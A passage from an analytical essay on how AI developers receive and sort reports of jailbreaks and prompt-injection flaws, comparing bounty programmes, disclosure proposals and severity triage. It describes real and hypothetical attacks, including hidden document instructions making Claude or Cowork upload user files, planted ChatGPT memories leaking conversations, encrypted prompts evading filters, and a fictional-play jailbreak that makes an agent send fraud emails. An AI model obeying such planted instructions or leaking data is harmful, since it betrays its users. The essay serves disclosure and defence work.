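| No | Yes | Vulnerability | Ana's napalm recipe |
| Yes | No | Real-world incident | A chatbot's mistaken advice about a medicine makes a user ill |
| No | No | Hazard | A test shows that a recruitment tool underrates older applicants |

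The form requires only six fields, though a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30. The optional fields appear only when earlier answers make them relevant, so someone reporting the recruitment tool wouldn't have to describe an attacker's methods. This design was a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted more detail.

At the end, the reporter can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. If Ana's story worked on four companies' models, she could notify all four with one submission. Depending on the type of harm, FLARE-AI can also send the report to a particular team inside a company, such as security, privacy or user support.

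The opening questions sort reports differently from the way companies do. Both Ana and Ben would say that someone with bad intent could use what they found, and their answers differ only because Ben has already suffered harm. If he had spotted the white text before the assistant read it, he and Ana would have received the same type of form. Ana's report would also be labeled a "vulnerability", although it usually wouldn't qualify as one under the CVE Program's rules. The second question may not separate many reports, since someone with bad intent could find a use for almost any flaw.

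The division between safety and security comes later, when the form uses the reporter's description of the harm to suggest where the report should go. The sorting still depends on facts from reporters, but they answer questions about what happened, which they have a fair chance of getting right, instead of guessing how a company has divided its work.

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up triage, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. In test sessions, they found and fixed confusing terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option. The sessions are useful evidence that researchers can fill in the form, but they provide little information about whether companies will handle the results better. Several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to it, but each can still apply its own scope. If Ana used FLARE-AI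 to send her jailbreak to OpenAI's safety bounty, OpenAI could still reject it as out of scope.

### Reports that nobody will act on

The main objection to a broad intake is that it invites reports nobody will act on. If a company says it wants to hear about every flaw, people will report wrong dates, tasteless jokes and versions of the grandmother story it has already seen many times. Staff will have to open these reports, and most senders will be disappointed. Someone who writes a careful report and hears nothing may not write again. Google at least makes it clear to Ana that she won't be rewarded for reporting a jailbreak.

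The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted similarly warned that a system could fill up with reports that differed only slightly in their prompts or outputs. They suggested software that recognises when differently worded reports mean the same thing. FLARE-AI could make the problem worse, because one person can send a worthless report to many organisations with little extra effort.

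Supporters reply that a few early questions can filter reports before anyone reads them. FLARE-AI's three questions stop only reports that involve child abuse material. They sort the rest by type, which helps staff but doesn't reduce the number of trivial complaints.

A company that wants to reduce the pile of reports needs questions that test whether a report meets some standard. OpenAI could turn its 50% rule into such a test by asking reporters how many times they tried the attack and how often it worked. The biological-weapons question on Anthropic's form for universal jailbreaks already works this way. Either test would work on a shared form that showed it only to the relevant people. Ana would see the question about biological weapons, but Ben wouldn't. If Ana's story failed the test, the company could use the form to tell her at once that it would keep her report as feedback but wouldn't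 reply.

These filters have limits. People can lie, particularly if an answer earns them money, and AI tools can fill in a long form as easily as a short one. Longer forms also discourage honest people, as the security researchers told Longpre and colleagues. And a strict test can exclude a serious problem, as the 50% rule might exclude Ben's.

However, a narrow scope has the same weakness. Google's open-source programme accepted only certain kinds of security report, and automated submissions still overwhelmed it. Publishing a list of exclusions deters people who read and care about the rules, and they probably don't send most of the bad reports.

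A shared intake also doesn't require the company to review every report individually. Google's safety teams could look for trends in content reports whether they came through a feedback button or a shared form. The form could automatically add Ana's report to the pool they study and send Ben's to an engineer. The company would have to pay for the software and for people to check doubtful cases, but it would be more likely to catch a report like Ben's when the sender thinks the assistant has merely made a mistake.

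## The case for giving safeguard bypasses their own full disclosure process

Even if a shared form gets Ana's report to the right team, the team doesn't have to do anything with it. Ben is better placed because a company with a vulnerability disclosure programme normally tells people like him what it accepts, works with them towards a publication date and credits them afterwards. Supporters of a full process for safeguard bypasses want serious jailbreaks to get the same treatment and to be judged by a published standard. They care less about who runs the process, so a company could adopt their view with either separate programmes or a single intake.

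### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues made an early version of this case in 2024, arguing that the usual definition of a vulnerability leaves out many of the failures people most want to report. Their main concern was bias, such as facial analysis software that misclassifies people of colour. People harmed by such software have had to rely on journalists, lawsuits and social media to get a company's attention.

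Their alternative, coordinated flaw disclosure, covers any flaw, defined as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer would define both in an extended model card, a document describing what a system is for and where it falls short. The maker of an image generator, for example, might promise under "intent" that its images will be safe for children and free of demographic bias. It would list under "scope" the known problems that it can't or won't fix in the next year.

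A report would then go through four steps:

1. The reporter submits at least one sample input, together with the output that the model should not have produced.
2. The company checks that the samples show what the report says they show.
3. The company decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the stated intent.
4. If the company rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel.

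The panel is the largest departure from ordinary practice. Cattell and colleagues object to letting a company make the final decision on a report, especially when nobody else can check the facts. Suppose someone submits 20 unfair decisions by a recruitment tool. The company may reply that the sample is biased, but only the company has the tool's other decisions. The panel could examine that data in confidence and settle the dispute without a public argument.

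The proposal would also have software rerun each reporter's samples automatically, even after the company accepted the report, because a fault that disappears from one version of a model can return in the next. If enough people used a model for something its model card didn't mention, that use would come into scope.

The weak point is that the developer writes the card. Ana's recipe would be evidence of a flaw if the company had promised in the card that its email assistant would never explain how to make weapons, but if the company had listed jailbreaks as a known weakness, it could turn her away, and the panel would have to agree. Cattell and colleagues accept this, and one of their sample entries describes a language model with no protections, for which prompt injections are out of scope. Users would at least know what the developer had declined to fix. But the process can't guarantee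 a hearing for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because each developer chooses what counts as a flaw.

Some researchers have applied software security's disclosure practices to flaws in AI models without needing a new institution. Cattell and colleagues cite Nasr, Carlini and others, who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, waited the 90 days standard in software security, and then published. But they were established researchers with a famous result, and Ana couldn't count on the same attention.

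### The British proposal

In September 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) took up a narrower version of the idea in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. The post covers safeguard failures but not the wider range of flaws. It discusses Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes; the bounty programmes offer rewards.

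The agencies started from the NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit*, which advises organisations to publish a dedicated email address or web form so that reports reach someone who can help fix the fault. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they also drew on AISI's tests of safeguards and its experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises principles for running a safeguard bypass disclosure programme. The programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and address any weaknesses before inviting outsiders in. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique ID numbers and tools for copying and sharing them.

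The agencies warned that triage could take a lot of staff time, and that having such a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They also wanted developers to have mature security management first, because a company without it might mishandle the reports. That is a sensible condition, since attackers would have good reason to break into a badly run inbox of biological weapons jailbreaks.

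They left several hard questions for further research:

- how to rate a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be deployed
- what incentives to offer
- how to repair the weaknesses that people find
- how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models
- how open a programme should be

A company would have to answer most of these questions before opening a programme, so the proposal is more an endorsement with ground rules than a finished design.

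It also draws the boundary in an unusual place. In *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, Ed Parsons (2026) quotes a passage in which the agencies list indirect prompt injection, alongside jailbreaking, as a way to bypass a safeguard. By that definition, Ana and Ben have both found a bypass, although Google's programmes separate their reports. A developer that followed the agencies' wording would need to decide which programme handled reports like Ben's.

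### The programmes that exist

Anthropic and OpenAI already run programmes for jailbreaks, mostly as invitation-only bounties. In the 2024 round described in Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, participants attacked safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. In May 2025, participants again tested unreleased filters, this time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). These rounds were closer to hired testing than to disclosure. They helped Anthropic find weaknesses before launch, but did not help someone who came across a jailbreak in a product already on sale.

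Later that month Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty, also by invitation, for the newly released Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people had seen on social media or other public forums. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* puts the top reward in Anthropic's current bounty at $35,000.

OpenAI has run its biology bounties as a series of contests. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (July 2025) asked for a single prompt that would defeat a ten-level challenge on biology and chemistry. The next round, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all ten questions in a new chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

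Unlike a security bounty, these contests guarantee a prize only to the first person to succeed. Two people who find different bugs in ChatGPT can both expect to be paid, but the GPT-5 terms guaranteed nothing to the second person who cleared the ten questions, even if they had used an entirely different method. This is an odd way to encourage reports, because OpenAI would still want to know about the second method.

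OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex. That July, OpenAI (2026) replaced the separate rounds with an ongoing private programme that accepts applications at any time, and doubled the reward to $50,000. That is more than OpenAI's basic reward for a critical security flaw in ChatGPT, but well below the security maximum that Pogorelec reports. OpenAI evidently thinks some jailbreaks are worth as much as serious security bugs.

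Anthropic took a different approach to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reports that around the beginning of July 2026, Anthropic said it would launch a programme on HackerOne for such jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. The programme is now open and pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

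| Programme | Who can take part | What it covers | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Invited researchers | Universal jailbreaks of unreleased safeguards, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited researchers | The same, for weapons only | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | Accepted applicants | One prompt that clears ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
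| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Accepted applicants | One prompt that clears five biology questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, ongoing since July 2026 | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a preset biology challenge | $50,000 |
| Anthropic cyber channel, July 2026 | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None |

None of these programmes offers everything a good security programme does. The current bounties that pay require secrecy, and the channel that lets people publish doesn't pay. Ana's napalm recipe wouldn't qualify for any of them, but few supporters of a full process would mind, since they mainly worry about jailbreaks that unlock many dangerous answers.

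Developers have reasons to restrict entry. Anthropic said it kept its bounties small so it could give participants timely feedback. Vetting is also safer, because a successful participant ends up with detailed answers about weapons. But it excludes talented people without a track record. The forum post suggests letting newcomers demonstrate their skills in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive.

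### Four measures and a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make the most detailed proposal for a full disclosure process in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Both have experience finding universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

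Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outsiders keep finding jailbreaks in even the most advanced models, and that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. Someone who posts a powerful jailbreak on social media gives attackers a chance to use it before the company can fix it, so finders need a private way to tell the company. As of March 2024, Willison had not heard of a real crime that depended on a jailbreak. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave now cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks.

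They say that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty program, or won't sign its NDA, has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons of mass destruction. This is too strong, since Anthropic publishes an email address for reporting jailbreaks and has run a form for universal ones. They have a stronger case when they complain that researchers can't see how companies grade reports and have no guarantee that anyone will act on them.

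They want developers to adopt four measures now:

- **Narrower NDAs.** Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers.
- **A public rubric.** It would be detailed enough for an expert in biology or security to work out whether a report qualified as severe. Ideally, reporters could appeal to an independent expert, and a company could overrule that expert only with its leaders' approval. It would publish how often it did so.
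- **Year-round channels.** These would cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two for one product.
- **Regular sharing between companies.** Developers would exchange data on jailbreaks and ways to stop them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered an agreement for this, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much its members use it.

The cyber channel shows that a developer can do some of this quickly. Anthropic opened it after a reported jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the channel's openness better than the severity of the risk does. Another possible reason is that security researchers are used to publishing weaknesses because defenders can use the information too, whereas far fewer people need to know how to get a model to help with a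 pathogen.

In the medium term, they want an independent clearing house to take over much of the work. It would verify reporters' identities, accept submissions all year and grade them against one rubric, with specialists judging whether dangerous answers were correct. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. After the embargo, it would pay the finder a bounty from a fund provided by the developers and help them publish. It would also release figures on the number of jailbreaks found in each model, their severity and how long the fixes took.

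The precedent for coordinated disclosure is the CERT Coordination Center, which has accepted reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988 and coordinates fixes when a fault affects several suppliers. FLARE-AI can already send reports to it. The case for coordination is especially strong for jailbreaks. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Without a shared embargo, if the same jailbreak works on four companies' models, one company could fix it and let the finder publish, leaving the other three exposed.

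A common rubric would also address the weakness in coordinated flaw disclosure, because a developer could no longer exclude a dangerous jailbreak by claiming little in its model card. Getting competing companies to agree on a rubric would be difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer likes to boast about how well its model resists attack, so it has a reason to understate the severity of a jailbreak. It has the same reason to argue for a lenient rubric.

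The clearing house would be an attractive target for spies and criminals because it would hold working jailbreaks, some of them not yet fixed, for many of the world's most capable models. Identity checks would prevent some abuse but would put off people who will only report anonymously. If the developers paid for the bounties, they could pressure the clearing house by threatening to withdraw. Even so, a developer would find it harder to bury a report that its competitors and a government had also received.

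### Patches and filters

The comparison with software security is weakest when it comes to fixes. Correcting a coding error usually stops the attack that relied on it, but a filter updated to catch Ana's story may still let a different story through. Google made a similar argument against a bounty for content problems.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments support this, since they cut the success rate of less similar variations by 93.6%. But if a type of jailbreak used to work half the time, it would still work about 3% of the time after a reduction of that size, so someone who made 100 attempts could expect about three successes. This is a great improvement for most forbidden requests, and the company might notice the 97 failures and ban the account, although one success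 could be enough for someone trying to make a biological weapon.

Repeated repairs seem to make attackers work harder. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI found that it could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). But CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* adds that AISI's testers, who once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, now needed longer. A disclosure process for jailbreaks should therefore aim to make attacks harder, and can't guarantee a permanent fix for each vulnerability.

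The number of jailbreaks is harder to reconcile with the software model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, publicly available techniques. They present this as evidence that the problem is urgent, but it also means that even the strict test of universality might not keep the number of reports small. If every combination got its own grade, embargo and bounty, the process could easily produce the triage burden that the British agencies warned about. Staff would need to group reports by the weakness they exploit, much as security bounty programs pay once for several bugs with the same cause. If a few examples can block a whole class of jailbreaks, grouping should be practical, and the company could test a group by checking whether one filter update stops every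 jailbreak in it.

A company can fix a hosted model for every user at once by updating its own servers, whereas people can take months to install a software patch. Models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download can't be fixed this way, because nobody can recall the copies. If a jailbreak also works on one of those models, publishing it may never become safe.

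When a software company announces a vulnerability, its customers learn that they need to install an update. Chatbot users have nothing to install and don't need to see the prompt that bypasses a safeguard. Other developers, governments and researchers can use the details, but a clearing house could pass these on privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep the prompts secret even after the fix and publish only a general account. They are asking for somewhat less public disclosure than software researchers get, and the difference is justified.

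Deadlines also depend on the threat of publication. If a software company ignores a report for 90 days, the finder can publish the details, which puts pressure on the company and lets customers protect themselves. Publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would endanger the public, and the developer knows that a responsible person won't do it. A deadline for these reports therefore needs some other consequence. The clearing house could name a developer that missed the deadline, without publishing the prompt, or ask a government to step in.

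Some jailbreaks will remain unfixed past any deadline because nobody knows how to stop them. OpenAI's safety bounty makes exceptions for reports outside its listed areas only if they include discrete steps for a fix, so it would probably reject many of these. By contrast, Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks lets staff raise a rating when no fix is likely soon. Anthropic's approach makes more sense for a disclosure process, because the developer, and probably its government, most needs to know about dangerous weaknesses that will stay open for months.

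## Whether reports can be sorted correctly on arrival

A company that runs separate programmes has to decide early which one should get each report. Ana's report is easy to place. Ben's is harder, because both the model and the software around it failed. In October 2025 Anthropic received a real report much like Ben's and misclassified it.

### The report that Anthropic closed in an hour

Anthropic had recently given Claude's code-running tool internet access, limited by default to a short list of addresses. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes his findings on the blog Embrace The Red, noticed that the list included Anthropic's own service for developers, where customers can store files.

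Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack in which the attacker hides instructions in a document. When the victim asks Claude to analyse the document, Claude copies the victim's last conversation into a file and uploads it to the attacker's Anthropic account. An attacker could steal up to 30 megabytes per file this way.

Rehberger reported the problem through HackerOne on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying that the issue was "explicitly out of scope" and that it considered the issue a matter of model safety. Rehberger replied that safety protects people from accidents, while security protects them from adversaries. He argued that the default network setting was a security vulnerability because it exposed private information.

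On 30 October Rehberger updated his post to say that Anthropic had confirmed leaks of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. He attributed the mistake to "a process hiccup" that the company would work on. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, Anthropic told him this only after he had published the attack. Nobody outside the company can know whether its staff would have caught the error without the publicity, which someone like Ben couldn't have generated.

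The mistake is understandable because Anthropic's bounty separates faults in its code from the model's responses, and this theft involved both. Claude obeyed the hidden text, and the network setting let the file out. Rehberger suggested leaving the model unchanged and letting the tool contact only the logged-in user's account. Claude might still obey a stranger after that change, but it could no longer send the file to the stranger's account.

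Anthropic's documentation could also have led victims to send evidence of a theft to the wrong channel. In it, Anthropic warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Anthropic then told users they could report issues with the "thumbs down" button, which was the channel for bad answers.

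### The same weakness in Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with the files on a user's computer and is meant for people who don't program. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor showed that Cowork had the same weakness. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user gives Cowork a folder of property documents and uploads a file that contains hidden instructions. Cowork then sends one of the documents to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking the user for approval. The document contains financial figures and partial social security numbers.

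PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but "not remediated" it. Anthropic had accepted the report as in scope about eleven weeks earlier, so the wrong label can explain only the first five days of the delay. Correct sorting gets a report to people who can fix the problem, but they may still not fix it.

Anthropic had warned Cowork's users about the risk. Its advice, listed in Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), included keeping sensitive files away from the agent and watching for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops, and agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect people who don't program to spot such actions.

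Anthropic has handled other leaks as security problems. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a chain of three weaknesses that let an attacker take sensitive data from a user's past conversations with Claude. Oasis reported them through Anthropic's disclosure programme and praised its responsiveness. By the time Oasis published, Anthropic had fixed the prompt injection and was working on the other two.

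### Disputes at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

Rehberger had received a similar answer from OpenAI in 2024. ChatGPT had gained a memory feature, which stores facts about a user for use in later conversations. In May, Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories when a user asked ChatGPT to read it. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue and "not, technically speaking, a security concern", according to a press account quoted on Schneier on Security in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024).

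In June he came back with a demonstration that was much harder to dismiss. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac app send the attacker everything the user typed from then on, along with the replies. In September OpenAI fixed the part that looked like a conventional leak by blocking the route by which the data left. Web pages could still plant memories, a problem OpenAI had called a safety issue.

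OpenAI's first decision had some logic, since Rehberger's May report did not show anyone losing data. But an outsider had changed what was stored in another person's account, which is a loss of integrity under the CVE Program's definition.

Tenable, another security firm, had trouble even reaching the right people with a related finding. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how instructions in the comments on a popular website could plant or steal memories. Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply that pointed to Bugcrowd. A week later OpenAI asked for the technical details of the "support ticket", and Tenable had to explain that it was trying to report a vulnerability.

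In Microsoft's best-known dispute, by contrast, the company seems to have followed its own rules. John Russell, a security engineer, reported four problems in Copilot. TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection* describes them: direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed the system prompt, a way to upload a forbidden file type by disguising it as text, and a way to run commands in the isolated environment where Copilot executes code. Microsoft replied that none of these crossed a security boundary, because the effects stayed within the user's own session and nobody gained access to data or privileges they shouldn't have had.

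Russell objected that Claude rejects the same inputs, so Microsoft can't dismiss the behaviour as an unavoidable limitation of language models. That is a fair argument for improving Copilot, but it doesn't identify anyone the behaviour harms. If Russell had broken out of the isolated environment and reached another customer's files, Microsoft's reasons would no longer have applied.

Microsoft reached the opposite decision in August 2026 about a Copilot attack that did steal data. The security firm Varonis had chained together three weaknesses, using malicious links and planted memories. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft gave the chain a CVE number and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and fixed it.

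In November 2025, a researcher found that hidden instructions could make Antigravity, Google's programming tool, leak a user's information. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* quotes the researcher as saying that Google had "flagged my report as intended behavior". Yet Google's page for bug hunters listed data theft and running code through prompt injection among Antigravity's known issues. Google wrote there that it was working to fix them, so new reports couldn't earn a reward. Google may have used a stock reply for a problem it already knew about, but a researcher who reads that a leak is intended will reasonably conclude that Google doesn't plan to fix it.

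These cases can't show how often companies sort reports wrongly, because outsiders hear about an error mainly when the reporter has the time and standing to publicise it, and correct decisions rarely make the news.

### Three reports under four policies

Testing the companies' policies requires a third example. Ana and Ben's colleague Cleo uses the same email assistant, which normally refuses to help with fraud. She tells it that she is writing a play about a con artist, and it writes a fake message from a bank and sends it to 200 addresses. All the addresses are hers because she is only running a test, but a criminal could use the same story to defraud strangers. As in Ana's case, the assistant did what its user wanted, but the victims of a real fraud would be outsiders who never used the assistant.

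The four policies seem to treat the reports as follows, if each company made the assistant.

| Company | Ana: a forbidden answer for the user who asked | Ben: a planted instruction leaks a user's mail | Cleo: a user's jailbreak makes an agent defraud strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Product feedback | AI bounty, as data theft | Probably product feedback |
| Anthropic | Separate email address | Security bounty, according to its correction in October 2025 | Separate email address |
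| OpenAI | Report Content form | Safety bounty, if the attack works at least half the time | Possibly the safety bounty |
| Microsoft | Shared portal, as a content problem | Shared portal, as a Critical vulnerability | Shared portal, probably as a content problem |

The companies largely agree about Ana's recipe, which none of them considers a security vulnerability. They also agree that Ben's leak belongs in a formal programme, but OpenAI classifies the attack as a safety issue, while the other three classify it as a security issue.

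A reporter therefore learns very little from the word "safety". Anthropic gave it as the reason for closing Rehberger's report, and OpenAI gave the same reason in 2024. Anthropic dealt with the mistake by reclassifying the report as a security issue, whereas OpenAI created a safety programme that asks for third-party injections that leak data. Either approach works for Ben if staff apply it consistently, but a researcher who finds the same problem in both companies' products has to describe it differently to each.

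The gaps are largest for Cleo's report. Google pays most for attacks that alter a victim's account or data, which a fraudulent email doesn't do. Google's 2023 criteria also excluded harmful uses of AI that were "already possible with other tools", and anyone can send a fake bank message without AI. Anthropic would treat the report as a jailbreak.

At OpenAI, Cleo could argue that her report is about an agent's harmful action, which the safety bounty covers, and that the jailbreak is only how she got the 200 emails sent. Microsoft would probably put her report under "malicious uses", one of its content categories, because the assistant acted for Cleo herself and not with another user's privileges.

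### Technique and consequence

The person who opens a report needs to place it quickly, and can sort it by technique or by consequence. When sorting by technique, they send the report to the safety side if the attack worked by prompting the model. When sorting by consequence, they send it to the security side if someone other than the attacker could lose data, control of an account or access to a service.

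| Disputed report | Sorted by technique | Sorted by consequence | Company's first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude uploads a user's conversation to a stranger | Safety | Security, for stolen data | Safety |
| ChatGPT stores false memories from a web page | Safety | Security, for an altered account | Safety |
| Copilot reveals its system prompt | Safety | Not security | Not a vulnerability |
| Copilot accepts a disguised file | Security | Not security | Not a vulnerability |
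| Antigravity leaks a user's information | Safety | Security | Intended behaviour |

Sorting reports by consequence would have prevented the errors over Claude and ChatGPT, while sorting by technique would have repeated them and may well have caused them. Sorting by technique would also have sent the disguised file to security engineers because of how Russell encoded it, even though nobody else was at risk. Neither rule would have helped with Antigravity, where the problem was the answer the researcher got, because staff in the right department can still give a misleading answer.

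A single technique can also lead to both kinds of harm. In August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Adversa showed that encrypted instructions on a web page could get past filters that scan only readable text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that the method made xAI's Grok leak users' chats and personal information, and that it had also bypassed safety rules in Google's Gemini. A company that sorted reports by technique would treat these as the same problem, although the Grok leak resembles Ben's case and the Gemini bypass may resemble Ana's.

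Sorting reports by technique is quick. A reader can often tell from the first line that a report involves a prompt, whereas working out who could be harmed and how may require understanding the whole product. The technique also indicates which specialists might help with a repair. It makes sense to record the technique, as long as nobody uses it as a reason to close the report.

Companies that already look at consequences can act quickly on reports like Ben's. In January 2026 Willison described an almost identical attack on Superhuman, an email product with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted instruction made the assistant send an attacker the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. Superhuman treated this as a high-priority incident and issued a fix.

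Staff can still misjudge the consequences, particularly if they consider only what happened in the reporter's test. Anthropic forbids researchers to attack accounts other than their own, and responsible researchers wouldn't want to anyway, so a good report of a leak will often describe someone stealing their own data. A hurried reader could mistake this for a harmless experiment in the reporter's own session, which is the usual description of a jailbreak. Staff should ask what a stranger could do to an ordinary user with the same method.

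In May, Rehberger reported that an attacker could plant memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI dismissed the report. His June report described a way to steal conversations that relied on those planted memories. Someone looking only for stolen data would have rejected the first report and accepted the second, even though the attacker gained lasting influence over the victim's account in both. A company could avoid this by treating any unauthorised change to another person's account as a security problem, even before anyone shows how to exploit it. In its 2023 criteria, Google already did this for injections that victims couldn't see.

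Staff can't be expected to foresee every way a small weakness might become a serious one. With enough imagination, a reader could see Russell's commands in an isolated environment as the first step of a disaster. Microsoft's approach is reasonable here because it can reject the report while the isolation holds and reconsider it if someone finds a way out.

### Cases that defeat both rules

Cleo's report is hard to place, whether a company sorts by technique or by consequence. The technique is a jailbreak, so at Google or Anthropic the report would go to a channel that mostly receives complaints about text. But strangers could lose their savings, so it also seems to belong with security. Security engineers may have no vulnerability to fix, though, because the assistant had permission to send Cleo's mail and no attacker broke into anything. The people who train the model need to stop it from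 writing the message, and the product team could limit how many strangers the assistant can write to at once.

Sorting reports gets harder if Cleo's agent can break into computers. Suppose she persuades it to attack a shop's website and it steals the customer records. The shop has suffered a security exploit, but for the AI developer, a safeguard has failed, and its engineers can't repair the shop's website. A developer that sorts reports by consequence must also determine whether the weakness is in its own product's permissions or in someone else's system.

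Reports of instructions planted in an AI assistant's memory are also hard to sort when no data is stolen. Microsoft found companies hiding such instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a reader clicks one, the instructions tell their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and warned that they could bias advice about health, finance and security without the user knowing.

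The report looks like a security matter because an outsider has changed something in the user's account. But the user has also lost an impartial answer, and someone who understands the subject has to judge whether the new answer is harmful. Recommending the wrong accounting software is a nuisance, while recommending the wrong medicine could kill someone. Security engineers can stop a link from writing to the memory, but they can't easily tell how much damage the biased answers have already done.

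Sometimes the reporter and the developer agree on what a flaw can do but disagree about who is responsible for it. In February 2026 the security firm LayerX reported a weakness in Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect Claude to programs on a user's computer. An attacker could put instructions in a calendar event. If the user then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude might carry out the instructions and give the attacker control of the computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic took no action because the flaw "falls outside our current threat model".

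A threat model is a company's account of which attacks it intends to defend against. Anthropic takes a similar position on a Claude Code mode that edits files without asking. If other software on the machine then runs those files, Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible and doesn't count the result as a vulnerability. This position is easier to defend when the user is a programmer who chose a risky setting than when the user is someone who asked an assistant to deal with their calendar. Sorting reports correctly can't settle the disagreement, because the right security engineer could receive LayerX's report and still reject it.

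Finally, a leak may involve no attacker. If Ben's assistant had leaked the sales figures through a simple misreading, he would have lost the same data. Rehberger's maxim would class this as a safety problem because it was an accident. But Ana is an adversary in the sense that she set out to defeat a safeguard, so the maxim would put her napalm recipe under security, where none of the four companies wants it. Rehberger also allows in his post that the adversary in the Claude leak could be the model itself, which makes accidents even harder to separate from attacks.

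A company needs someone from security and someone from policy to read reports like these before anyone closes them. OpenAI's promise to move reports between its two bounties partly meets this need, but a report that moves still has only one owner at a time. In the marketing-button case, an engineer could block the route into the memory while a specialist in harmful content checked the advice users had been getting. Either of them, working alone, could in good faith mark the report as resolved without addressing the other half of the problem.

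## Whether one severity scale can rank both kinds

When security and policy staff share a queue, they have to decide which report to handle first. Security teams normally start with the highest severity score. Microsoft doesn't give content reports a severity rating, so its shared portal has no common scale for ranking a dangerous jailbreak against a leaked mailbox. A company that wants to rank them together needs a score that makes sense for both.

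### How the standard software score works

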